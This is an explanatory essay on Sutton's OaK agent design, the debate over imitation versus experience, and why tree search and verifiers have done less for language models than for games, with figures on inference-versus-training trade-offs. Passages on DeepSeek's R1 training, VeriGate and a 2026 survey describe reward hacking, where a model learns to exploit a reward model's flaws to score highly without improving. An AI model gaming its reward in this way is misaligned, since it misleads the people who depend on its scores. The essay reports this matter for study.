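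### Planning in Oak

Sutton's own design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill with a stopping point, such as walking to the door. The knowledge is a transition model, which predicts where each option will lead. In a lecture abstract, MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, listed five steps that the agent repeats:

1. Create a new feature, meaning something to notice about the world.
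2. Set itself the problem of bringing that feature about.
3. Learn a way to solve the problem.
4. Learn a model of what the solution does.
5. Plan with that model.

Sutton illustrated the idea at MIT with a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next. Speaking for the baby, he asked whether it could make a toy's sound happen again, which is the kind of problem babies try without being told to. If the baby found, for example, that shaking the toy worked, it could use that knowledge later in the same situation.

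The last step is search, as in AlphaGo. AlphaZero could look ahead because its programmers gave it the rules of the game. A kitchen or a job has no such rules, so OaK's agent would have to learn what its actions do and correct its model whenever a prediction is wrong.

Options are meant to keep this search to a manageable size. One of Sutton's examples is a six-hour journey from California to Edmonton. A traveller who chose among ten movements ten times a second would make 216,000 decisions, and the number of possible plans would have about 216,000 digits. With ten options such as "drive to the airport" and "take the flight", there are only 10,000 possible four-step plans. AlphaGo reduced the depth of its search by estimating the value of unfinished games. OaK would also reduce search depth, by making each step much longer.

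In the Sequoia podcast, Sutton said that AI had no examples of learning a model and then planning with it, though he suspected someone might find a counterexample. A well-known one is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned its own model of Atari games, Go, chess and shogi and searched with it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* cites the MuZero paper. Javed had immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to planning with abstractions that the agent has discovered itself. MuZero looked ahead one move at a time, so it doesn't contradict the narrower claim.

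OaK does not yet work as a complete system. Sutton told his MIT audience that he had no large-scale examples to show, mainly because the design needs reliable continual learning, which nobody has. Networks that keep training forget, and they also tend to lose their ability to learn. His group's partial remedy for this loss, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets little-used units to small random values. He also wants each parameter to have its own learning rate, so that a new example changes only the parameters it should. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that he said in Shanghai in July 2026 that artificial general intelligence might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away.

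That same month, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own* quoted Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and saying they need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans as it runs, on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. The lab's first research post described a training method that learned a real pattern in noisy data where standard methods also learned the noise. This result covers only one component, so it can't show how a whole agent would compare with a language model.

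Javed admitted that the 20-watt goal is impossible today, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably use more power than that. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks is why companies with products to sell won't try this route. He may be right, but that means Oak Lab's early results will give outsiders little evidence about whether the idea works.

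### Can a mimic make discoveries?

Sutton opened *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from June 2026, with an old joke about a reviewer who finds a researcher's work both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He said this was exactly true of generative AI. A model's output is good when it follows the training data, because the data were good, but its departures from the data are random.

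He argued that discovery requires trying many things, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. Evolution, the scientific method, reinforcement learning and search all do this. A model that has only learned from examples produces varied outputs, because its software picks tokens partly at random. But it has no way to evaluate those outputs, so it does not retain the good new ideas among them.

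Within months of Sutton's speech, AI systems had proved several famous conjectures. The proofs look both novel and good, but they do not contradict his claim, which was limited to systems based only on supervised learning. He said that developers had augmented some language models into something more, and his list of systems capable of real discovery included AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, as DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero, includes all three of his steps. A proof checker that picks out one valid proof from a thousand attempts does the same job without changing the model.

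The proofs would count against Sutton if a model that had only learned to predict text had written them at the first attempt, with no checking along the way. A simpler example already challenges the strongest form of his claim. A network that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum that nobody has ever written down, so its answer is new without being random or copied. Sutton could reply that the method of addition came from the data, but then "novel" has to mean a new method, and it becomes harder to say where imitation ends.

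The speech is therefore mostly right about a kind of system that leading developers no longer rely on for hard problems. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* raised the more useful question of how far evaluation can extend beyond games, programming and other tasks a computer can check.

### Replies from the language-model side

Patel accepted much of Sutton's criticism but not his conclusion. He thinks imitation gives a model a starting point for learning from experience. He borrowed Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel. The supply is limited, but burning it isn't a mistake, because nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels.

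The way reinforcement learning works supports him. An untrained network picks tokens almost at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer to an olympiad problem is about 1 in 10⁵⁰. Every attempt would earn a reward of zero, so there would be nothing to reinforce. AlphaZero, by contrast, could start from random play because a game of Go against itself always has a winner, however badly both sides play.

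When Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience, Sutton agreed that nothing rules it out in principle. In practice, he said, starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad". He thought this was because people become attached to that knowledge, but admitted he was speculating.

Results from Go give his view some support. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Still, Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, which supports the point Patel made about the original AlphaGo, that a program can start from human data and still become superhuman.

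The complaint that language models have no goal is also out of date for reasoning models, which receive rewards for correct answers. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called this the main new training stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison 2025). Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics in the interview, where he said a model can have the goal of finding a proof and the work is "more like standard planning". He was more concerned about the physical world, whose rules an agent has to learn. Patel granted that people design the exercises behind even these new rewards, and that a single reward after tens of thousands of tokens carries very little information.

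Karpathy (2025) conceded in *Animals vs Ghosts* that people shape language models at every stage, from the text to the mixture of reinforcement learning tasks, and that nobody has a clean algorithm that could be let loose on the world to learn. But he doubted that such an algorithm exists, because Go is a tiny, closed world and animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes because evolution prepared its brain. It could never do so if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet text instead, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution".

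The zebra example shows that an individual learner can benefit from a great deal of knowledge gained beforehand, which is also Patel's point. It doesn't show that knowledge can come from something other than experience, because evolution is a process of trial and error, and Sutton used it in his speech as an example of discovery.

By 2026 the two sides both saw the lack of continual learning as a problem with language models, but they still disagreed about how to fix it. Javed said on the Sequoia podcast that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that his big disagreement is with stopping the learning afterwards. Patel listed the lack of continual learning among the basic gaps in current models. He wouldn't be surprised if a fairly simple addition to language models were enough, such as letting a model decide when to train itself on something. Javed thinks developers would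 have to train a new model from scratch, with algorithms that learn how to keep learning.

### Did human ingenuity ever leave?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton within a week with an objection to the lesson itself, *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that deep learning still relied on human ingenuity, but for different tasks. People no longer wrote rules for recognising a cat, but they designed the network, including the convolution that lets it recognise a cat anywhere in the picture, and they collected and labelled the photographs. Brooks wanted any comparison of methods to count this work.

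Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made a related argument in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and concluded that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing. If better data and training methods can make up for a large difference in size, performance depends on more than compute.

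People also have to choose the task and define a goal that a program can score before either search or learning can begin. The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* observed that the fields in Sutton's essay all have goals that are easy to measure, such as winning a game or matching a transcript. Most organisations find it hard to define what they want, let alone make it measurable.

Sutton agrees with part of this. He told Patel that when deep networks generalise well, it is because researchers kept trying things until they found a version that did. His best answer is that researchers can follow the lesson and still be clever. In the Sequoia podcast he said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. He objects to building in knowledge of the subject, such as a list of good chess positions. Such knowledge helps less and less as computers improve, while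 an idea about how to learn can become more valuable.

Brooks's own example provides a test of this answer. In 2020, researchers at Google trained a transformer on images without building in convolution. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The human-designed rule had helped most when data were scarce, as Sutton would predict. But in 2023, researchers at DeepMind found that convolutional networks could match transformers when trained with a similar amount of computation. The rule had become unnecessary, but it didn't hold the networks back, so the example doesn't support that part of the lesson.

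The answer works less well for data and tasks. Javed asked what would happen to the supply of synthetic data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on vacation. He meant the question as a criticism of language models, but it also supports Brooks, because it suggests how much those models still depend on people. Sutton hopes that an agent will one day choose its own problems and that its core design will fit in about five pages of code. People would still have to write that code, and for now they also decide what counts as a reward.

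## Why tree search over text has done less than in games

A search has to score its candidates, just as reinforcement learning has to score a model's attempts. The rules of chess and Go provide the score, but nobody knows how to score most writing reliably. Games also give a search program several other advantages, and together these explain much of why Monte Carlo tree search, which transformed computer Go, has done far less for language models.

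### What a game provides

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Searching three moves ahead in chess therefore covers about 43,000 sequences, while searching three tokens ahead covers about 10¹⁵ and may not reach the end of a phrase.

These figures overstate the difficulty, because a language model gives nearly all of those tokens a negligible probability and can prune the tree much as AlphaGo's policy pruned the 250 moves available in Go. A harder problem is that a token is the wrong unit of choice. Every chess move changes the position, but two continuations of a proof can differ in every word and still contain the same idea, so a search that treats them as separate branches wastes computation. The decisions that matter, such as whether to try induction, have no fixed length, and the text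 doesn't mark where they end.

The rules of chess also give a program an exact simulator, since a position and a move determine the next position. Text has a simulator only in the trivial sense that adding a sentence produces a longer text. A model can add "so *n* must be even" when *n* is odd, and everything the search builds on that line may be worthless.

A finished chess game has an undisputed result, but a finished answer to a mathematics problem has one only if somebody knows the solution or can check it, and a finished essay has none. AlphaZero learned which positions tend to win by playing millions of games with known results. To train a model to judge half-written solutions in the same way, a developer needs many finished solutions with reliable marks, and the first half of a solution has to contain some evidence of how it will end.

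### Tree of Thoughts

The best-known early attempt at tree search over text used a task with most of the advantages of a game. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the player can compute 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, then 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and finally 4 × 6 = 24.

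A program outside the model ran the search. It asked GPT-4 to propose next equations, then asked it three times whether the numbers left after each one could reach 24, with "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" as the answer. It kept the five best candidates and repeated the process until it had three equations. GPT-4 served as both the policy and the value function, without any extra training.

On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote a single chain of thought and 74% with tree search. About 60% of the single chains failed at the first equation. Even a tree that kept just one candidate at each step solved 45%, so much of the gain came from comparing possible steps before committing to one.

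The tree also used much more computation. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), it visited about 70 nodes per game and called the model four times per node, for a total of roughly 280 calls. But sampling more chains did not close the gap. With 100 chains per game, at least one was correct in only 49% of games, and counting those games as solved assumes a perfect judge to pick out the correct chain, which the tree did not have.

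The Game of 24 is very small, however. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) puts the number of distinct expressions for any four numbers at nearly 13,000, all of which an ordinary program can check in an instant. Yao and colleagues also tried creative writing, where GPT-4 voted on alternative plans for a four-paragraph passage. They reported better results there too, but their evidence was GPT-4's own scores and blind comparisons by some of the researchers, which is much less certain than checking that an equation equals 24.

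### Scoring each step

For harder mathematics, researchers tried to train the missing value function. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct. A **process reward model** scores each step, so it can find where a solution goes wrong.

OpenAI built the most influential reward model for scoring individual steps, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the most of this expensive work, the researchers chose wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, because it had misjudged at least one step in each.

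The finished model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each score 0.82. If one of them gets 0.1 instead, the score drops to 0.08.

When the system used a process model's score to choose among many sampled solutions, it solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems. On 234 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, selecting by the process model's score gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. The process model's advantage on MATH grew with the number of samples.

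This search did not use a tree, because the reward model scored only completed solutions. Using the model to guide a tree search is also difficult because a process reward model estimates whether the steps so far are correct, while a tree search needs an estimate of whether they will lead to a correct answer. "Let *x* be the numerator" may be a correct line in a solution that never reaches one. Lightman and colleagues partly allowed for this by having labellers mark unreasonable steps as negative, but whether a step is reasonable often becomes clear only at the end.

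### DeepSeek's failed attempts

DeepSeek tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search before settling on the simpler training that produced R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, explains why in its supplement.

Process rewards were hard to use because the team had to define a step and then judge whether each one was right. A line of algebra is a natural step, but general reasoning has no obvious equivalent. Labels from other models might not be good enough, and people could not label enough steps for training at that scale.

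DeepSeek's researchers expected reward hacking even with a working reward model. In reward hacking, the model being trained learns to earn high scores without getting better at the task. A rule that compares a final answer with the known one leaves little room for this, but a neural network gives some bad answers high scores, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce them. Retraining the reward model to correct these errors takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

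The tree search experiment followed AlphaZero's loop. The team prompted the language model to tag its reasoning steps, which gave a search program places to branch. A pretrained value model guided the search through a set of training questions. The team then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle.

One obstacle was that the search space grows far faster with tokens than with chess moves. To keep it manageable, the team limited how far the search could extend each node. The search could then get stuck in a local optimum, a solution better than its close variants but worse than one in a distant part of the tree.

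The value model caused a more fundamental problem. It guides every step of the search, so its errors lower the quality of the answers that both models learn from next. AlphaGo improved because its value function kept getting better, but DeepSeek could not reproduce this cycle.

Another part of the supplement suggests why. In a long chain of thought, the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. A bad move in Go can't be taken back, but a reasoning model can notice a mistake 3,000 tokens later and still earn the full reward. The start of the chain is therefore weak evidence of how it will end. By making R1 better at correcting itself, reinforcement learning probably also made its partial answers harder to evaluate.

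DeepSeek's comparison of two training algorithms supports the same conclusion. PPO, a standard algorithm, uses a value model, while the one DeepSeek chose for R1 does not. PPO did considerably worse on MATH with its usual settings, but nearly caught up when the team changed one so that training relied on the final reward instead of the value model's predictions along the way. The test used a small model, but it suggests that those predictions did more harm than good.

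DeepSeek did not claim that process reward models or tree search are bound to fail. Its account of the failures contains no scores, so other researchers can't tell how close the attempts came to working. It reported that, after training, a process reward model can still rank finished answers or guide a search, and that tree search can improve results at inference if a good value model already exists. But DeepSeek could not make the model improve repeatedly by learning from its own tree search.

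R1's results left little room for search at inference to gain by choosing better among sampled answers. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an olympiad qualifying exam, R1 averaged 79.8% with one attempt. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 86.7%, or 26 problems. At least one of the 64 answers was right for 90.0%, or 27 problems, so a perfect verifier choosing among them would have solved one more problem than voting did.

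### Finding an answer and recognising it

The difference between those last two figures is often very large for a weaker model or a harder exam. More computation can help to generate a right answer without helping to pick it out.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

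If a model's chance *p* of solving a problem in one attempt is 1%, 250 attempts will include a right answer 92% of the time. A benchmark's pass@*k* is the average of this probability over problems of different difficulty, so it tends to rise more gradually. For example, if the model has a 10% chance per attempt on half the problems and a 0.1% chance on the rest, its pass@*k* is 33% with ten attempts, 55% with a hundred and 82% with a thousand. Almost all of the early gain comes from the easier problems, while the later gain comes from the harder ones.

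*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found steady growth of this kind across mathematics and programming, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. (The first author is Bradley Brown, not the poker researcher Noam Brown.) Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from solving 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems to 7.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model from DeepSeek went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

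Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

The programming results depend on having a good test suite before anyone has fixed the bug. The same tests picked out the successful attempts and graded them, so the 56% score applies when the programmer already has a way to recognise the right fix. Often the programmer has to write that test too. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had unreliable tests, which could give different results for the same code.

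Their mathematics results show what happens without such a test. With Llama-3-8B on MATH, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers tried choosing a final answer by voting, with a learned reward model, and with a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. Out of 128 problems, the extra samples included right answers to about 20 more, but the selection methods gained at most about one.

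Lucky guesses probably don't explain most of this. The researchers read 105 chains of thought that reached the right answer on an easier set of word problems, and more than 90% were sound. Even on problems the model rarely solved, its correct answers usually came with valid reasoning that a better verifier could have recognised.

### Why voting stops helping

Majority voting is the easiest way to use many samples because it needs no verifier. It raised Minerva's MATH score from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains soon level off. According to the original Minerva paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), 64 samples were enough for 97% of the accuracy that voting reached with many more.

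*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. For example, a model might answer 12 with probability 40%, 15 with probability 30%, and many other answers with the remaining 30%. With enough samples, voting almost always selects 12, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to nearly 100% if 12 is right but lowers it from 30% to almost zero if 15 is right. The score then equals the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct, and only a change in the model or the prompt can raise it.

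Voting, which takes the most common answer among many samples, makes a fairly good model more consistent, but it can't pick out a correct answer that few samples reach. With 64 votes, GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. When a medium-sized version of Minerva produced 256 samples per problem, voting scored 43.4% on MATH, though at least one sample had the right final answer for 84.5% of the problems. Some of those samples used faulty reasoning, but Minerva's developers estimated that more than 68% of the problems had a correctly reasoned solution among the samples.

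### When the verifier makes mistakes

To use those rare successes, a system needs a verifier that can distinguish them from the failures. A verifier that is right most of the time may still be far too inaccurate, because wrong answers can greatly outnumber right ones.

Suppose the model that succeeds 1% of the time is paired with a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the model produces about 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the answers it accepts are right. Drawing more samples doesn't raise this percentage, because accepted right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion.

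If a share *p* of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts all of those and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share falls as *p* falls, so a verifier that is excellent on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Accepted answers that are right, if the verifier passes 5% of wrong ones | If it passes 0.1% of wrong ones |
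|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this matters in practice. They had models write short programs and used the HumanEval benchmark's modest tests as the verifier. Then they ran every accepted program on a much larger set of hidden tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger set.

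Weaker models produced more of these false positives. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples, because too many of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

Repeated attempts are also less worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. Models solve most easy tasks within a few tries, so a program that first passes on the fiftieth is probably for a hard task, where false positives are common. The best limit depends on the assumed harm of an error, and for some models it was much higher when that harm was small. The argument doesn't apply to proof checkers, because they don't accept wrong proofs.

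Voting or a second verifier can compensate for some of an imperfect verifier's mistakes. In the example above, 250 attempts would produce on average 2.5 right answers and 12 wrong ones that pass. If the wrong answers were all different, a vote among the accepted answers would often find the right one. A second verifier that also passed 5% of wrong answers, but independently of the first, would raise the share of right ones from 17% to 80%. If both verifiers made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. Language models trained on similar text may well miss the same errors, so a developer has to test whether their mistakes overlap.

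Tree search needs an even more accurate verifier, because it acts on the verifier's judgments before it has a finished answer. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial verifiers that looked up the right answer and then reversed their score a set fraction of the time. They had a language model write database queries and solve school mathematics problems, and compared tree search with choosing the best of a few finished answers. Tree search did worse when the verifier was right 80% of the time or less, and began to do better at about 90%.

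GPT-4 Turbo, the best language model tested as a judge, picked the right program from a pair 94% of the time in school mathematics but only about 76% of the time for database queries. With language models as judges, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the simpler method and improved results by almost nothing. These accuracies are out of date because much better models have since appeared, but tree search may still be sensitive to the judge's errors.

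The experiment also showed that a perfect verifier cannot replace a value function, because it can recognise a correct query but can't guide the search before one is found. Even with a perfect verifier, tree search sometimes failed on database queries that another method solved. In 12 of the 25 such cases, it chose the wrong partial query from several with equal scores. This could happen early on, when no attempt had yet produced a correct query and every branch scored zero.

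### Tree search moves into training

Researchers kept trying to copy AlphaZero after DeepSeek's attempt failed. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) added Monte Carlo tree search to the training of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They started from a later version of Nvidia's *ProRL* model, which had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and was barely improving any more.

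DeepSearch treats a stretch of 256 tokens as one move, which avoids both the huge number of single-token branches and the need to decide where an idea begins. From a partial solution, the model writes several possible continuations, and the search extends them until they reach an answer or the maximum depth. A program compares each answer with the known one, and the search passes a score of +1 or −1 back along the path, giving later steps more weight. When every answer is wrong, DeepSearch trains on the one the model was most confident about, to correct the error.

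The search estimates the worth of each step by checking the finished answers that grew out of it against the known answers to the training questions. It therefore doesn't need a separate value network to predict the outcome of a half-written solution, which was the part of AlphaZero's method that gave DeepSeek the most trouble. Wu and colleagues also reduced the computation by searching only on problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time, and by storing the solutions they found.

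| Training added to the same starting model | GPU-hours | Average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| 325 ordinary steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| 1,875 ordinary steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| 50 steps with tree search | 330 | 62.95% |

Tree search gained 1.25 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for ordinary training with about the same computation. Almost six times as much ordinary training still gained less than tree search. This is evidence that tree search can help a language model learn. But the gain is small, the model is tiny by current standards, and it had already gained most of what it could from ordinary training.

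DeepSearch's results depended as much on the details of its search as on the decision to use one. The first, plain version lowered the score to 60.27%. The search clearly beat the starting model only after changes to how it assigned credit to individual steps and how it chose where to look next. When every answer was wrong, training on a random one instead of the one the model was most confident in removed more than two-thirds of the gain. AlphaZero's method also has design choices, but the same method worked in chess, shogi and Go. Nobody has yet shown that DeepSearch's settings work for larger models or other subjects.

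### Results from 2026

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of systems that use tree search with language models. It reports gains of 10–40% over a single answer in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. In open-ended writing, search usually brought only marginal gains. When a reward model was a poor guide to correctness, more search could make the answers worse, because the search found and exploited the reward model's mistakes.

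The 10–40% figure somewhat overstates the benefit of tree search, because a tree uses far more computation than the single answer it is compared with. A more informative comparison would give the same amount of computation to independent samples or a longer chain of thought. Wei and colleagues noted that published gains often mix the effect of the search with differences in model size and in the computation used for checking, and they proposed that researchers report each of these separately.

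Learned verifiers have improved. Early process reward models scored each step. Newer ones can write out their reasoning first, which lets them use more inference compute to judge a step. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model that gives a reason before it marks each step as correct or incorrect. Other researchers now train step verifiers with formal proof tools instead of human labels, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

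*VeriGate* (2026) reports that models trained directly on process rewards can still learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, the weakness that worried DeepSeek. Where possible, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against explicit rules. The program is harder to exploit, but it can check only steps whose requirements someone can write down.

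Researchers have also begun to use step-by-step scoring outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies it to answering questions from retrieved documents, where a step can be logically valid but unsupported by the passage it relies on. The reward model checks each step for both validity and support, and its scores guide a tree search. The language model then trains on pairs of better and worse steps from the tree, so the results of the tree search end up in the model's parameters, as in DeepSearch.

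### Is the obstacle permanent?

For problems with a definite answer, the evidence suggests that tree search has been limited by current verifiers and value functions rather than by anything inherent in text. Vocabulary size is the least convincing explanation. Go has too many possible games to list, yet search worked there once programs had a good policy and value function. DeepSearch shows that a model can learn from a search that moves in chunks of text instead of single tokens.

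The ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues described holds at any budget, but a better verifier raises it. In the earlier example, cutting the verifier's false positives from 5% to 0.1% raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 91%. Searching for rarer solutions requires better verifiers as well as more computation, because the tolerable error rate shrinks along with the chance of success. If one attempt in 100 gives the right answer, a verifier can pass only about one wrong answer in 900 for 90% of accepted answers to be right. If one attempt in 10,000 does, the verifier can pass only about one in 90,000.

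A general value function for partial solutions looks harder to build than a good verifier. DeepSearch didn't need a value function because it checked complete answers against known solutions, but that can't be done for a new problem, whose solution isn't known. A search program could instead finish each partial solution many times and let a verifier judge the results, much as early Go programs used rollouts. That works if some of the attempts succeed, but on a problem where they all fail, every branch looks equally bad, as happened in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

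For open-ended writing, the difficulty is closer to one of principle, because two careful readers can disagree about which letter of condolence is better without either being mistaken. A more accurate verifier would not settle their disagreement. A developer can train a model to predict one group's preferences and search for text that scores well, but the search will then favour text that the model overrates. Better prediction would reduce this problem, but it would not provide a definitive result like checkmate.

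Even with much better verifiers, a separate tree search might never help language models as much as it helped in Go. AlphaGo Zero's network could not reconsider a move, so an outside program had to explore the alternatives. A reasoning model already does some of this in its chain of thought, which is why a perfect verifier could add very little on the exam used to test R1. An outside search can help more on problems where the model almost always fails, but it also needs the most accurate verifier there.

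## How much training a unit of search can replace

Even when search works, a developer has to decide whether to use compute for search or to train a better model. Noam Brown estimated that 20 seconds of search in poker did as much as 100,000 times more training. That would strongly favor search, but he extrapolated the figure from one family of games. A more careful measurement comes from Hex, a game simple enough for one researcher to train about 200 programs and test them with different amounts of search.

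### The exchange rate in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because it has few rules and gets harder as the board grows. He trained AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing about 700 million games between them. He used MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, as a fixed reference point.

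During training, every model built a search tree of 64 nodes before each move. When both sides searched equally, a model with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games, until play came close to perfect. Jones then varied the search during play on the 9×9 board from one node (no lookahead) to 512. For each tenfold increase in training compute, Jones could cut the compute used during play to about one-fifteenth without losing playing strength.

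The rate compounds, so with 100 times the training, a program needs only about 1/225 of the inference to perform as well. For a network of fixed size, that would shrink a 512-node search tree to about two nodes. Little more than two tenfold increases in training would therefore leave no search to replace.

Jones had thought inference compute was much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might arise. A search can stop after examining the replies to a single blocking move, but training has to adjust parameters that also determine the program's moves in millions of other positions, without making those moves worse.

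This explains why the absolute amounts differ so much. The largest training runs on the 9×9 board took about 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a hundred million times as many as one 64-node search with the largest network. If the program has only a few moves to make, multiplying the search by 15 adds far less computation than multiplying the training by ten. But the number 15 does not follow from this explanation, which Jones offered only after seeing the result. Search in Hex also has all the advantages that a game provides, so there was no reason to expect the same rate for language models.

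### Easy questions and hard ones

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured how far extra inference could make up for a language model's smaller size. It compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on 500 competition problems from MATH. The larger model answered each problem once. The smaller one could use extra computation to revise its answers several times, or to generate many solutions for a process reward model to choose among.

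To be fair, the comparison had to give both models the same total computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and answering about two, so making a model *M* times larger multiplies both costs by *M*. For the same total, the smaller model can therefore multiply its inference by

*M* + 3(*M* − 1) × (training tokens / generated tokens).

The result depends on how many tokens the model will generate over its lifetime. Snell and colleagues tested three levels of use, for which the formula gives these allowances when *M* is 14:

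| Tokens generated in use for each training token | Inference the smaller model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times as much |
| 0.79 | 63 times as much |
| 22 | 16 times as much |

If people will use a model only lightly, training takes most of its total computation, and avoiding a larger training run frees a great deal of computation for each answer. Heavy use spreads that freed computation over far more answers, leaving less for each.

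The researchers also sorted the problems into five groups by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy and medium problems, extra inference usually beat the larger model, at least when expected use was light. The larger model usually did better on hard problems, and it won on more of the problems as expected use grew. None of the search methods made much progress on the hardest fifth.

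Several features of the comparison favoured the smaller model. The larger model got no extra computation at inference. It had also trained on the same amount of text as the smaller one, whereas a developer with 14 times the computation would normally use some of it to train on more text. The researchers also did not count the computation used for the 2,048 attempts by which they judged each problem's difficulty.

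However, their methods for using inference were crude by later standards. The model they had trained to revise its work turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the versions. Lookahead search, the method closest to Monte Carlo tree search, generally did worst for the computation it used. By choosing the best method for each level of difficulty, they matched the results of ordinary sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation. How much training a unit of inference can replace therefore depends on how well a developer uses the inference, and a better method changes that amount even if the model stays the same.

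### Rates across many models

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for Epoch AI, compares several ways to trade compute between training and inference. These include sampling repeatedly and filtering the results, and training a small model on far more text than usual, which takes more compute at first but less for each later answer. The report's rule of thumb is that a developer could cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. The rate in Hex is near the favourable end of that range.

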